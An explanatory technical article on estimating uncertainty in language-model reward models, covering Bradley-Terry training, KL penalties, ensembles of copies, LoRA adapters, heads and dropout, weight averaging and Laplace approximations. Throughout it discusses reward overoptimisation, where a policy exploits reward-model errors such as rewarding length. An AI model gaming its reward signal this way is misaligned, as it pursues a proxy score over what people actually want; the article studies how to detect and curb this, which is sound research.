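# Ensembles and uncertainty estimation in language-model reward models

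## What does it mean for a reward model to be uncertain?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models because human judgement is too slow and costly to supply at every step of training. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labour. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calculates that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

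A trained reward model returns a score for any response, including responses unlike any in its training data. The score alone doesn't show whether the training data included thousands of similar examples or none. An uncertainty estimate is a second number that should indicate this.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label recording which of them a person preferred. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries, added a small layer that outputs one number, and trained the network to predict the labels. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

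P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the prediction is that A wins 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of four points gives 0.98.

For each pair, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the response the person chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all pairs. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which complicates comparing scores from several reward models.

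*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each annotator has a private utility for each response, random disturbances shift both utilities at the moment of judging, and the annotator picks the response whose utility is then higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the annotator's choice probabilities match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. This derivation applies to a single annotator, but training data usually pool many, and the reward model then learns to predict the average of their probabilities.

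A single score also places all responses on one line, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But this restriction can help when a true score exists. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a toy case of this kind. A reward model can use every comparison that involves a given response, while a model that learns each pair separately can use only that pair's labels and has a looser guaranteed limit on its error.

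### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy, the language model whose responses the reward model scores, produces n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without retraining either model.

The alternative is to change the policy itself by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, a policy that maximises the learned reward and nothing else may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, and maximise

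average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ original policy).

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, one draws responses from the new policy, takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new policy than under the original, and averages the results. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one response that the original gave 1% of the time has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat.

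Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training. Errors in the reward model still influence the policy, though. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.5, a response scored one point too high gets about seven times the weight it should have.

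Best-of-n sampling also moves the distribution of responses. Researchers long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for its divergence from the original distribution, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is an upper bound, not the exact value. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if selection always picks the better output, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and grows without limit. The formula can still be a fair approximation for language models if each response is improbable enough that the n draws rarely include repeats. It also shows that best-of-n moves the distribution gently, since even 12,500 samples per prompt produce a divergence of at most 8.4 nats.

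### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model. They trained a series of policies against the same reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Raising a policy's score so far that true quality stops improving or declines is called overoptimisation.

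Measuring the effect with human labellers at every step is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score throughout. Most later experiments on uncertainty penalties copy this design.

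With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, losing its entire gain by α/β. Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

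Gao and colleagues expected the main cause of the downturn to be failure out-of-distribution, that is, on responses unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. On this account, the damaging errors occur where training data are thin, so a good measure of uncertainty due to limited data should be high there. Under ordinary assumptions, independent random noise in the proxy score would not explain the downturn. Selecting hard on the proxy would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise by less than the proxy score, but it would keep rising.

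The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much the number of comparisons matters, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. That peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40 per cent over this range. In their theory, the divergence worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More labels therefore help only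 slowly, which is a good reason to care about which ones are collected.

The gold-model design has weaknesses that affect all work built on it. Gao and colleagues noted that reward models may correlate substantially with one another, so a proxy and its gold model could share errors that a person would catch. The design also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. In addition, the original labels contained no disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) flipped a random 25 per cent of labels to imitate human annotators, whose agreement rates they put at 60 to 75 per cent, but random flips are a crude imitation if people disagree for reasons.

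### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign a probability of 50 per cent to each answer in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary and learn that it means head, but no amount of study will let them predict the toss.

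Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with information. For a reward model, aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels, such as that from annotators who disagree, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is what the model has not learned, and more preference pairs could reduce it. One prediction often contains both. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a person who has just picked up an unfamiliar coin and is unsure both how the next toss will fall and whether the coin is fair. A thousand tosses would remove only the doubt about fairness.

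### What a prediction of 0.5 can mean

The Bradley-Terry formula returns a single probability, and different situations can produce the same value. A prediction of 0.5, for example, may occur because the two responses are nearly identical and equally good. It may also occur because the annotators are divided. If half of them would pick A 95 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent of the time, the pooled probability is 0.5, though hardly any of them are indifferent. Or the pair may come from a subject absent from the training data, and the scores may be close by accident.

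Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets of human preferences and found real disagreement on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts, and most were not errors. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

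A reward model also does not reliably return 0.5 when it should. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on majority votes and measured the probability it gave to whichever response it scored higher. The average was 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and still 0.66 where most of them had called a tie. Predictions for pairs that divided annotators were similar to those for pairs they agreed on. Training on every individual vote lowered the probabilities but did not separate these two groups. Ignorance can also accompany any predicted probability. For example, a reward model that has wrongly learned to reward length will give a rambling answer a high score and a probability near 1.

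A single reward score doesn't show how far off it could be. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, gives each response a lower and an upper plausible score and uses both in the Bradley-Terry formula to get a range of probabilities. In the earlier example, the scores were 2 and 1, and the predicted probability that A wins was 0.73. If each score could be off by 0.2, that probability lies between 0.65 and 0.80. If each could be off by 2, it lies between 0.05 and 0.99, and the prediction of 0.73 is almost useless. The most common way to get such a range is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure their disagreement, which is the spread of their scores for the same input. If five members all predict 0.5, this suggests that the responses are tied or that people are divided over them. If their predictions range from 0.1 to 0.9 and average 0.5, the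 spread suggests that the models haven't learned which response people prefer. This inference depends on the members being independent, because if all five have learned the same mistake, they will agree on it.

### Three uses for the estimate

An obvious use of an uncertainty estimate is to subtract a penalty from the reward during optimisation where uncertainty is high. The KL penalty, by contrast, penalises every departure of the policy from its starting point, good or bad. Gleave and Irving objected that it may hold back performance on tasks very different from pretraining. If the uncertainty estimate were good, a penalty based on it would apply only to departures where the reward model has little information to judge the output.

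Uncertainty can also guide the choice of which pairs to label next. The distinction between the two kinds matters here, because labelling should focus on pairs where the model is uncertain for lack of data, and a predicted probability near 0.5 does not identify them. When Gleave and Irving selected the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspected that human labels for many of the selected pairs were close to a coin toss, so each label added little information.

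The remaining use of an uncertainty estimate is to decide which cases to refer elsewhere. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a system can often refuse or delay a decision. A reward model with a usable uncertainty estimate could score the easy cases itself and pass the hard ones to a better judge, such as a larger model or a person. This helps when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. It helps much less with the two necklace answers, because a better judge would still have to choose between people who want different things.

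## How is an ensemble of reward models built, and what does it cost?

Disagreement between reward models can reveal uncertainty only if the models differ. Models that start from the same weights, train on the same preference pairs and minimise the same loss tend to end up alike, so an ensemble needs some source of variation. Larger differences usually require more compute. The options range from several complete reward models, which require the most, to one model with random noise in its last layer, which requires the least.

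An ensemble needs more training than a single reward model, more memory to hold the weights, and more computation to score each response. The scoring computation adds up because reinforcement learning needs a score for every response that the policy produces. Almost all of a reward model's weights are in the backbone, the large pretrained network that turns text into features, and very few are in the head, which turns those features into a score. The table shows what five members need for scoring if the backbone has 7 billion weights of two bytes each.

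| Design | What differs between members | Memory for weights | Backbone runs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | All weights | 70 GB | 5 |
| Separate copies, resampled data | All weights, and the training pairs | 70 GB | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | Small additions to the backbone, and the heads | Just over 14 GB | 5 |
| Linear heads on one backbone | The heads | 14 GB | 1 |
| Dropout before the head | Which features reach the head | 14 GB | 1 |

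Training takes several times more memory for each weight that it changes, because the optimiser also stores a gradient and running averages.

### Separately fine-tuned copies

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with identical data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the head's initial weights and the order of the training pairs. The five backbones started out identical and diverged slightly only because of these two differences.

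Coste and colleagues considered an ensemble relatively inexpensive, because the other way to get a more robust reward model was to use a larger one, which would have required new pretraining. The policy's final gold score improved noticeably when they went from three members to four, but little from four to five.

Their largest reward model had only 1.3 billion parameters, however, and using several copies is harder with larger models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, used 7-billion-parameter models and reported that they could not run reinforcement learning against three separate copies, because all three had to be in memory at once. The algorithm they used, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), already needs memory for the policy, a copy of the original policy for the KL penalty, and usually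 another network that predicts future reward.

Copies of one pretrained model also inherit whatever that model learned in pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes. These pretrain ensembles require the most compute of any ensemble design.

### Resampled training data

Ensemble members can also differ in their training data. In bootstrapping, each member trains on its own sample of the preference pairs, drawn at random with replacement, so some pairs can appear more than once and others not at all. If the sample is as large as the original set, each pair has about a 37 per cent (1/e) chance of being left out. With 46,000 pairs, each member therefore sees only about 29,000 different ones.

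Resampling imitates collecting the dataset again. If a score changes a lot from one resample to the next, it depends heavily on which pairs happened to be in the data. But resampling cannot add a subject missing from the data. If no pair concerns tax law, no member's sample does either, and any disagreement about tax law must come from the random seeds.

Bootstrapping takes as much compute as training ordinary copies, and each member learns from less information. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because training on less raises the error on held-out pairs. Others have bootstrapped their reward models anyway. *RewardUQ* lists Gleave and Irving among them, as well as Lou and colleagues in a 2025 paper.

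### Putting the scores on a common zero

The members' scores need a common zero before they can be compared, because the Bradley-Terry formula leaves each member's zero point arbitrary. Suppose one member scores a pair of responses (2, 1) and another scores it (12, 11). Both predict that the first response wins with probability 0.73. But their scores for that response, 2 and 12, have a standard deviation of about 7, which suggests high uncertainty even though the members' predictions are identical.

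Subtracting each member's overall average does not solve the problem because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the zero point can also vary from prompt to prompt. The problem also affects other ways of combining the scores. A cautious developer might use the lowest score in the ensemble, but in the example that score always comes from the first member, so the second has no influence.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of this freedom during training. For each preference pair, they add a penalty to the loss:

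η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here η is a small positive number. The pair (2, 1) sums to 3, which squares to 9, while (12, 11) sums to 23, which squares to 529. The penalty is zero for both members when they score the pair (0.5, −0.5), which keeps the difference of 1 and therefore the predicted probability. The penalty discards no real information, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt contain no information about whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. Reward models that learn from absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, already have a fixed zero and do not need the penalty.

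*RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, in its own search over settings, the selected weight for this term was zero for three of the ten backbones on which it trained ensembles of heads. One possible reason is that small heads start with scores near zero, and the preference loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not directly change their average.

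The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the members' score levels may differ again on unfamiliar prompts. The spread of the members' score differences between two responses to the same prompt is a more robust measure, because subtracting the scores cancels any constant a member adds to both. In the example, both differences are 1, so the spread is zero.

### LoRA adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight matrix in the backbone. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

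W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. An ensemble stores W once and gives each member its own B, A and head.

An ensemble of k separate reward models has k(M + L) weights, where M is the number of weights in the backbone and L the number in a head. A LoRA ensemble shares one backbone, so it has only M + k(L + D) weights, where D is the number in each adapter. It saves much less computation than memory, because each adapter changes the backbone's intermediate results, so eight members need eight runs through the backbone to score one response. Because of the computation involved, *RewardUQ* trained eight-member LoRA ensembles only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters, while its ensembles of heads used backbones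 of up to 32 billion.

Adapters also need a suitable backbone. Zhang and colleagues found that adapters performed poorly on a language model that had not been trained to predict rewards, so they trained in two stages. They first fine-tuned the whole backbone with three heads on one preference dataset, then used a second dataset to train a separate adapter and head for each ensemble member. All the members share the first stage, so they also share any mistakes learned in it.

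The members may also be too similar. At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so BA is zero and every member has the same backbone. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, observed that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the cause was a lack of diversity, since each member learns only a small update to shared weights.

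Zhai and colleagues' remedy is to reward the members for having different A matrices. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one tall matrix with N × r rows, where r is the rank of each adapter. The stack has rank r if the members are identical, because the extra rows repeat existing directions, and rank N × r if all the rows are independent. Maximising the rank directly is computationally intractable, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that training cannot raise the measure by making all the entries larger.

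For example, two members might each have an A matrix with a single row. If both rows are (1, 0), the stacked matrix has singular values √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, and the ratio is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training increases this ratio while also fitting the preference labels.

Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the backbone, a single fully fine-tuned reward model correctly predicted 68.5 per cent of held-out human preferences about helpfulness. The plain LoRA ensemble predicted 71.0 per cent and the diverse one 72.0 per cent. On summaries, with a backbone of about 330 million parameters, both ensembles reached 69.7 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for the single model. Training the diverse ensemble updated 1.25 per cent as many weights as full fine-tuning on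 the larger backbone and 4.53 per cent as many on the smaller one.

The diversity term had a clearer effect on how much the ensemble members disagreed. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy against each kind of ensemble and tracked this disagreement as the policy moved away from its starting point. With plain LoRA, disagreement rose rapidly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence. This made it hard to tell responses with high gold scores from those of overoptimised policies, which appeared at roughly 50 to 100 nats. With the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually.

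The accuracy comparison included no ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies, so it does not show how much using adapters reduces diversity. The diversity term acts only on the A matrices, which can differ without producing different scores. The preference loss applies to the members' average score, so no individual member has to fit the labels, and some of the spread may be errors that cancel in the average. Computing singular values also slows training.

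### Several heads on one backbone

An ensemble needs much less compute and memory if its members share a backbone and each has only its own head. The backbone processes the response once, and every head turns the same features into a score. With 4,096 features, a linear head has about 4,100 weights, so a hundred heads add only about 410,000. *RewardUQ* used 20 larger heads, each a network with two layers of 128 units. With 4,096 features, each of these would have about 540,000 weights, and all 20 together would have about 11 million, less than 0.2% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter backbone.

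If the backbone stays fixed, a developer can compute the features of every training response once, store them, and train all the heads on them. The features must already contain the information the heads need to score responses. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, methods with a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model.

Heads on the same features easily end up alike. For a linear head on fixed features, the preference loss is shaped like a bowl, usually with a single lowest point. Heads with different random starts all move towards that point if training continues long enough, and their disagreement shrinks everywhere, including where data are scarce. *RewardUQ* counters this with a second penalty, which holds each head near its random start:

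(λ/d) × ‖θ − θ_init‖²

Here θ is the head's d weights, θ_init is their initial values, and λ is the strength of the penalty. When many training pairs provide information about a direction in feature space, the labels outweigh the penalty and the heads agree on that direction. When few do, each head stays near its own initial values, so the heads disagree about responses that vary in that direction. The spread is therefore widest where data are scarcest, as it should be for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Randomised prior networks use a related method that adds a fixed random function to each ensemble member.

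Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, tested whether heads sharing a backbone could replace full copies of the reward model in reinforcement learning. They put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone, trained the backbone along with the heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. For comparison, they trained three separate reward models of the same size. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model to evaluate the resulting policies.

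The policy trained against a single reward model overoptimised. Policies trained against the ensemble of three heads on a shared backbone and the ensemble of three separate models reached similar gold scores, both better than the single-model policy's. The separate models needed nine passes over the training data, three each, while the shared backbone needed one.

The result is encouraging, but the full ensemble might have performed better with more members. Ahmed and colleagues chose three, saying that earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from the fourth. The gold model also came from the same family of language models as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may have shared some of their errors.

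### Comparing copies, adapters and heads

Zhang and colleagues compared ensembles of separate copies, LoRA adapters and linear heads. Each ensemble had three members and returned the mean of their scores. They used the ensembles for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 judged how often the resulting responses beat those of an older model, GPT-3. In best-of-n sampling with n at 50, 100 and 200, all three ensembles beat a single reward model, and the separate copies and the LoRA ensemble did best. In reinforcement learning, where the separate copies did not fit into memory, the LoRA ensemble did better than the linear heads.

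Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the one trained with linear heads scored 4.20, with margins of error of 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap is only weak evidence that LoRA is better. The paper reports 4.16 for a policy trained with the separate copies, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that reinforcement learning could not run with them.

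These results rank the designs by the quality of their average score, not by how well the spread between members predicts errors. Averaging can improve a reward model because some of the members' random errors cancel, even if the spread contains no useful information. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, performance hardly changed.

### Dropout masks

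Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on when the model scores responses. The model scores the same response several times, with a different random subset switched off each time, and the spread of the scores serves as the uncertainty estimate. These random subsets take the place of ensemble members, so the method needs only one set of trained weights.

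If the masks apply only to the features that enter a linear head, the backbone runs once and each extra score costs almost nothing. Masks deeper in the network require a new run through every later layer. The version that *RewardUQ* tested is more expensive than its description suggests. It uses a policy trained directly on preference pairs and derives a reward from how much more likely that policy makes a response than a reference policy does:

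r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy and π_ref the reference policy. The masks come just before the policy's last layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that layer has about 600 million weights. *RewardUQ* uses 20 masks, and running the layer once for each mask takes more computation than one run through a 7-billion-parameter backbone.

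The cheap version has a weakness of its own, which is visible in the formula for its spread. Suppose a linear head multiplies each feature z by a weight w and adds up the results. If dropout removes each feature with probability p and scales up the survivors to compensate, the variance of the score is

p/(1 − p) × the sum of w²z² over all features.

This formula does not include the number of similar training examples, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights and features. A response similar to thousands of training examples can therefore have the same spread as an unfamiliar one. The developer also sets the overall size of the spread by choosing p. For a given set of weights, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1, the range that *RewardUQ* searched, makes the variance 11 times as large. Dropout is still used for reward models, and *RewardUQ* cites two papers from 2025 that rely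 on it.

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, then averaged their corresponding weights to make a single network. This still requires a separate training run for each model, but scoring with the averaged network takes only as much memory and time as scoring with one of the originals.

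Averaging the weights of networks trained from scratch generally does not work. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough together that a weighted average of two of them is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity. The models still have to differ for averaging to improve on them, so Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate. They also started some runs from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised fine-tuning. On summaries from policies outside the training data, the averaged network was about as accurate as an ensemble that averaged the models' scores.

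The two methods differed more when Ramé and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the training labels. Averaging weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging scores, and it was more accurate on out-of-distribution summaries. They explain this with a simplified linear model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging weights gives it p², because averaging scales the feature by p in the backbone and again in the head. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn then outweighs one that 10 per cent learn by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Features that help to memorise individual wrong labels tend to be learned in fewer runs.

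In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against the weight average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The larger language model that had labelled the training data also judged the comparisons. Averaging the weights of ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise peak performance, perhaps because the additional four were less accurate. An ensemble that averaged scores did worse than the six-model weight average, but it was limited to two members because of cost. A weight average of two models, which is a fairer comparison, also beat it.

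Weight averaging discards information about how much the ensemble members disagree. If two members score one response 3 and −3, and another 0.1 and −0.1, the averaged network may return a number near zero for both, which would not reveal that the members disagreed far more on the first. Running the original models as well would recover this information, but would also require the extra computation that averaging avoids. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, and add that ensembles of scores can combine models with different architectures or pretraining.

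Averaging also preserves any mistake that all the models make. If they all rely on summary length, the averaged network probably will too. In the simplified model, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, even if it is unrelated to quality.

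## How can a single reward model estimate its own uncertainty?

The Bayesian approach is to train one reward model instead of an ensemble, then calculate which other weights would have fitted the same preference pairs almost as well. The more a response's score varies across those weights, the less well the data determine it. The calculation is simplest for the last layer, where it fits into one formula.

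### A Gaussian over the last layer

*RewardUQ* tested this version, which it calls a Bayesian linear head. The backbone stays fixed and turns each prompt-response pair into a list of features z. The score is a weighted sum of these features, r = θᵀz, where θ is the list of weights to learn.

The method starts from a prior, which describes the weights that are plausible before any data arrive. Here the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. Finding the most plausible weights θ given the prior and the labels is ordinary Bradley-Terry training with an added penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖².

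The next step is to measure how firmly the data hold θ in place. Suppose the features of a training pair differ by d = z(chosen) − z(rejected). The loss for this pair is −log sigmoid(θᵀd), so it changes only when θᵀd changes. Its second derivative with respect to θᵀd is w = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the chosen response. Adding up all the pairs and the prior gives the curvature matrix

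H = λI + Σ w d dᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. H describes how steeply the total loss rises as θ moves away from its trained value. In a steep direction, even nearby weights fit the labels much worse, so the data have settled the matter. In a flat direction, many weights fit about equally well.

The Laplace approximation turns this into probabilities by treating the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained θ, with covariance H⁻¹. The score is a linear function of the weights, so its standard deviation follows directly:

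u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The factor w is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. A pair that the model already predicts with near certainty adds little curvature, because the model would predict its label about equally well with larger weights. But w depends on θ, so a developer who keeps collecting labels has to recompute the whole sum after every model update. Das and colleagues dropped w for this reason in a 2025 paper, and *RewardUQ* does the same. Without w, each new pair adds one fixed term to H.

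This shortcut treats every pair as at least four times as informative as it is, so u is too small by a factor of two or more where data are plentiful. *RewardUQ* multiplies u by a constant, but one constant can't correct u both in directions with much data and in directions with none. The unweighted matrix also doesn't depend on the labels, so u is the same whether annotators agreed on every pair or split evenly, and it stays low even if a linear head fits their choices badly.

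### A worked example

Suppose there are only two features, the length of a response and the number of jokes in it. In each of 100 training pairs, the chosen response is one unit longer and has the same number of jokes, so every difference is (1, 0). With a prior precision of 1 and no weighting, H is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 + 1 = 101 and 1. Its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/101 and 1.

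A response with features (1, 0) therefore has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or about 0.10, down from 1 before training. A response with features (0, 1) still has an uncertainty of 1, because the 100 comparisons reduced only the uncertainty about length, not about jokes.

This can happen even when jokes are common in the training data, because it depends on how often a feature differs between the two responses in a pair. If every response contained exactly one joke, the feature would cancel in each difference, and the labels would contain no information about whether people like jokes.

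For the same reason, the uncertainty about a comparison can be much smaller than the uncertainty about either score. The responses (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1, nearly all from the joke they share. Their difference is (1, 0), and substituting it for z gives an uncertainty of 0.10. Comparing the extremes of two separate score ranges, as *RewardUQ* does, would allow the difference to be off by 2.

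### When a policy exaggerates a familiar feature

Suppose the reward model in the example has learned that each unit of length is worth one point, and a policy starts to write longer and longer answers. A response with features (s, 0) scores s and has an uncertainty of 0.0995s. Subtracting c times the uncertainty leaves

s(1 − 0.0995c).

For any c below about 10, this keeps rising with s, so the penalty reduces the gain from extra length but never eliminates it. A larger c would make extra length lower the score, but it would also deduct more than ten points for a single joke. The underlying problem is that every head considered is linear in the features. If people like longer answers only up to a point, no plausible θ can represent that, so the spread among plausible values of θ can't reveal it.

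Penalising the variance u² instead gives a score of s − cs²/101, because the variance grows with the square of s. With c = 1, this score peaks at a length of about 50 and then falls.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers built from piecewise linear layers. If someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, the confidence of an ordinary network approaches 1. With a Gaussian over the last layer, the mean and standard deviation eventually grow in proportion, and the confidence levels off below 1. Their approximate formula for the predicted probability is

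sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)),

where m is the mean and v the variance of the network's output. Averaging over the Gaussian pulls the probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the predicted winner stays the same.

The protection this gives depends on the covariance. In the example, m is s and v is s²/101, so the formula levels off at sigmoid(16) as s grows, which is below 1 by about one part in ten million. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior lowers both this ceiling and the confidence on inputs close to the training data. Most language models rescale their features before the last layer, which limits how far any one feature can grow, but a policy can still gain by exaggerating features within that limit.

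### Extending the Gaussian to LoRA adapters

The last-layer method treats the features as given. If the backbone maps a sound argument and a fallacious one to the same features, both get the same score and the same uncertainty. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, accounted for some error in the features by placing the Gaussian over the LoRA weights inside the network. They trained a reward model in the usual way and computed the Gaussian afterwards.

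The score is not a linear function of these weights, so the method replaces it with a straight-line approximation around the trained values:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ_trained) + gᵀ(θ − θ_trained).

Here θ contains the adapter weights, and the gradient g measures how much this response's score changes when each weight changes slightly. If the Gaussian has covariance Σ, the variance of the score is gᵀΣg. This is the last-layer formula with g in place of z, and for a linear head the two are identical. Two responses with the same final features can have different gradients, so this method can assign them different variances. It assumes that the linear approximation remains accurate over the whole range of plausible weights.

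Computing Σ requires further approximations. A 16 by 4,096 adapter matrix has about 65,500 weights, so its curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. The method, called Laplace-LoRA, typically approximates that matrix by combining two smaller ones. In this example, they would be 4,096 by 4,096 and 16 by 16, with about 16.8 million entries in total.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in a gold-model experiment. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of the policy's responses, and the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on those labels. They then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the average gold score of the response that best-of-n sampling would select.

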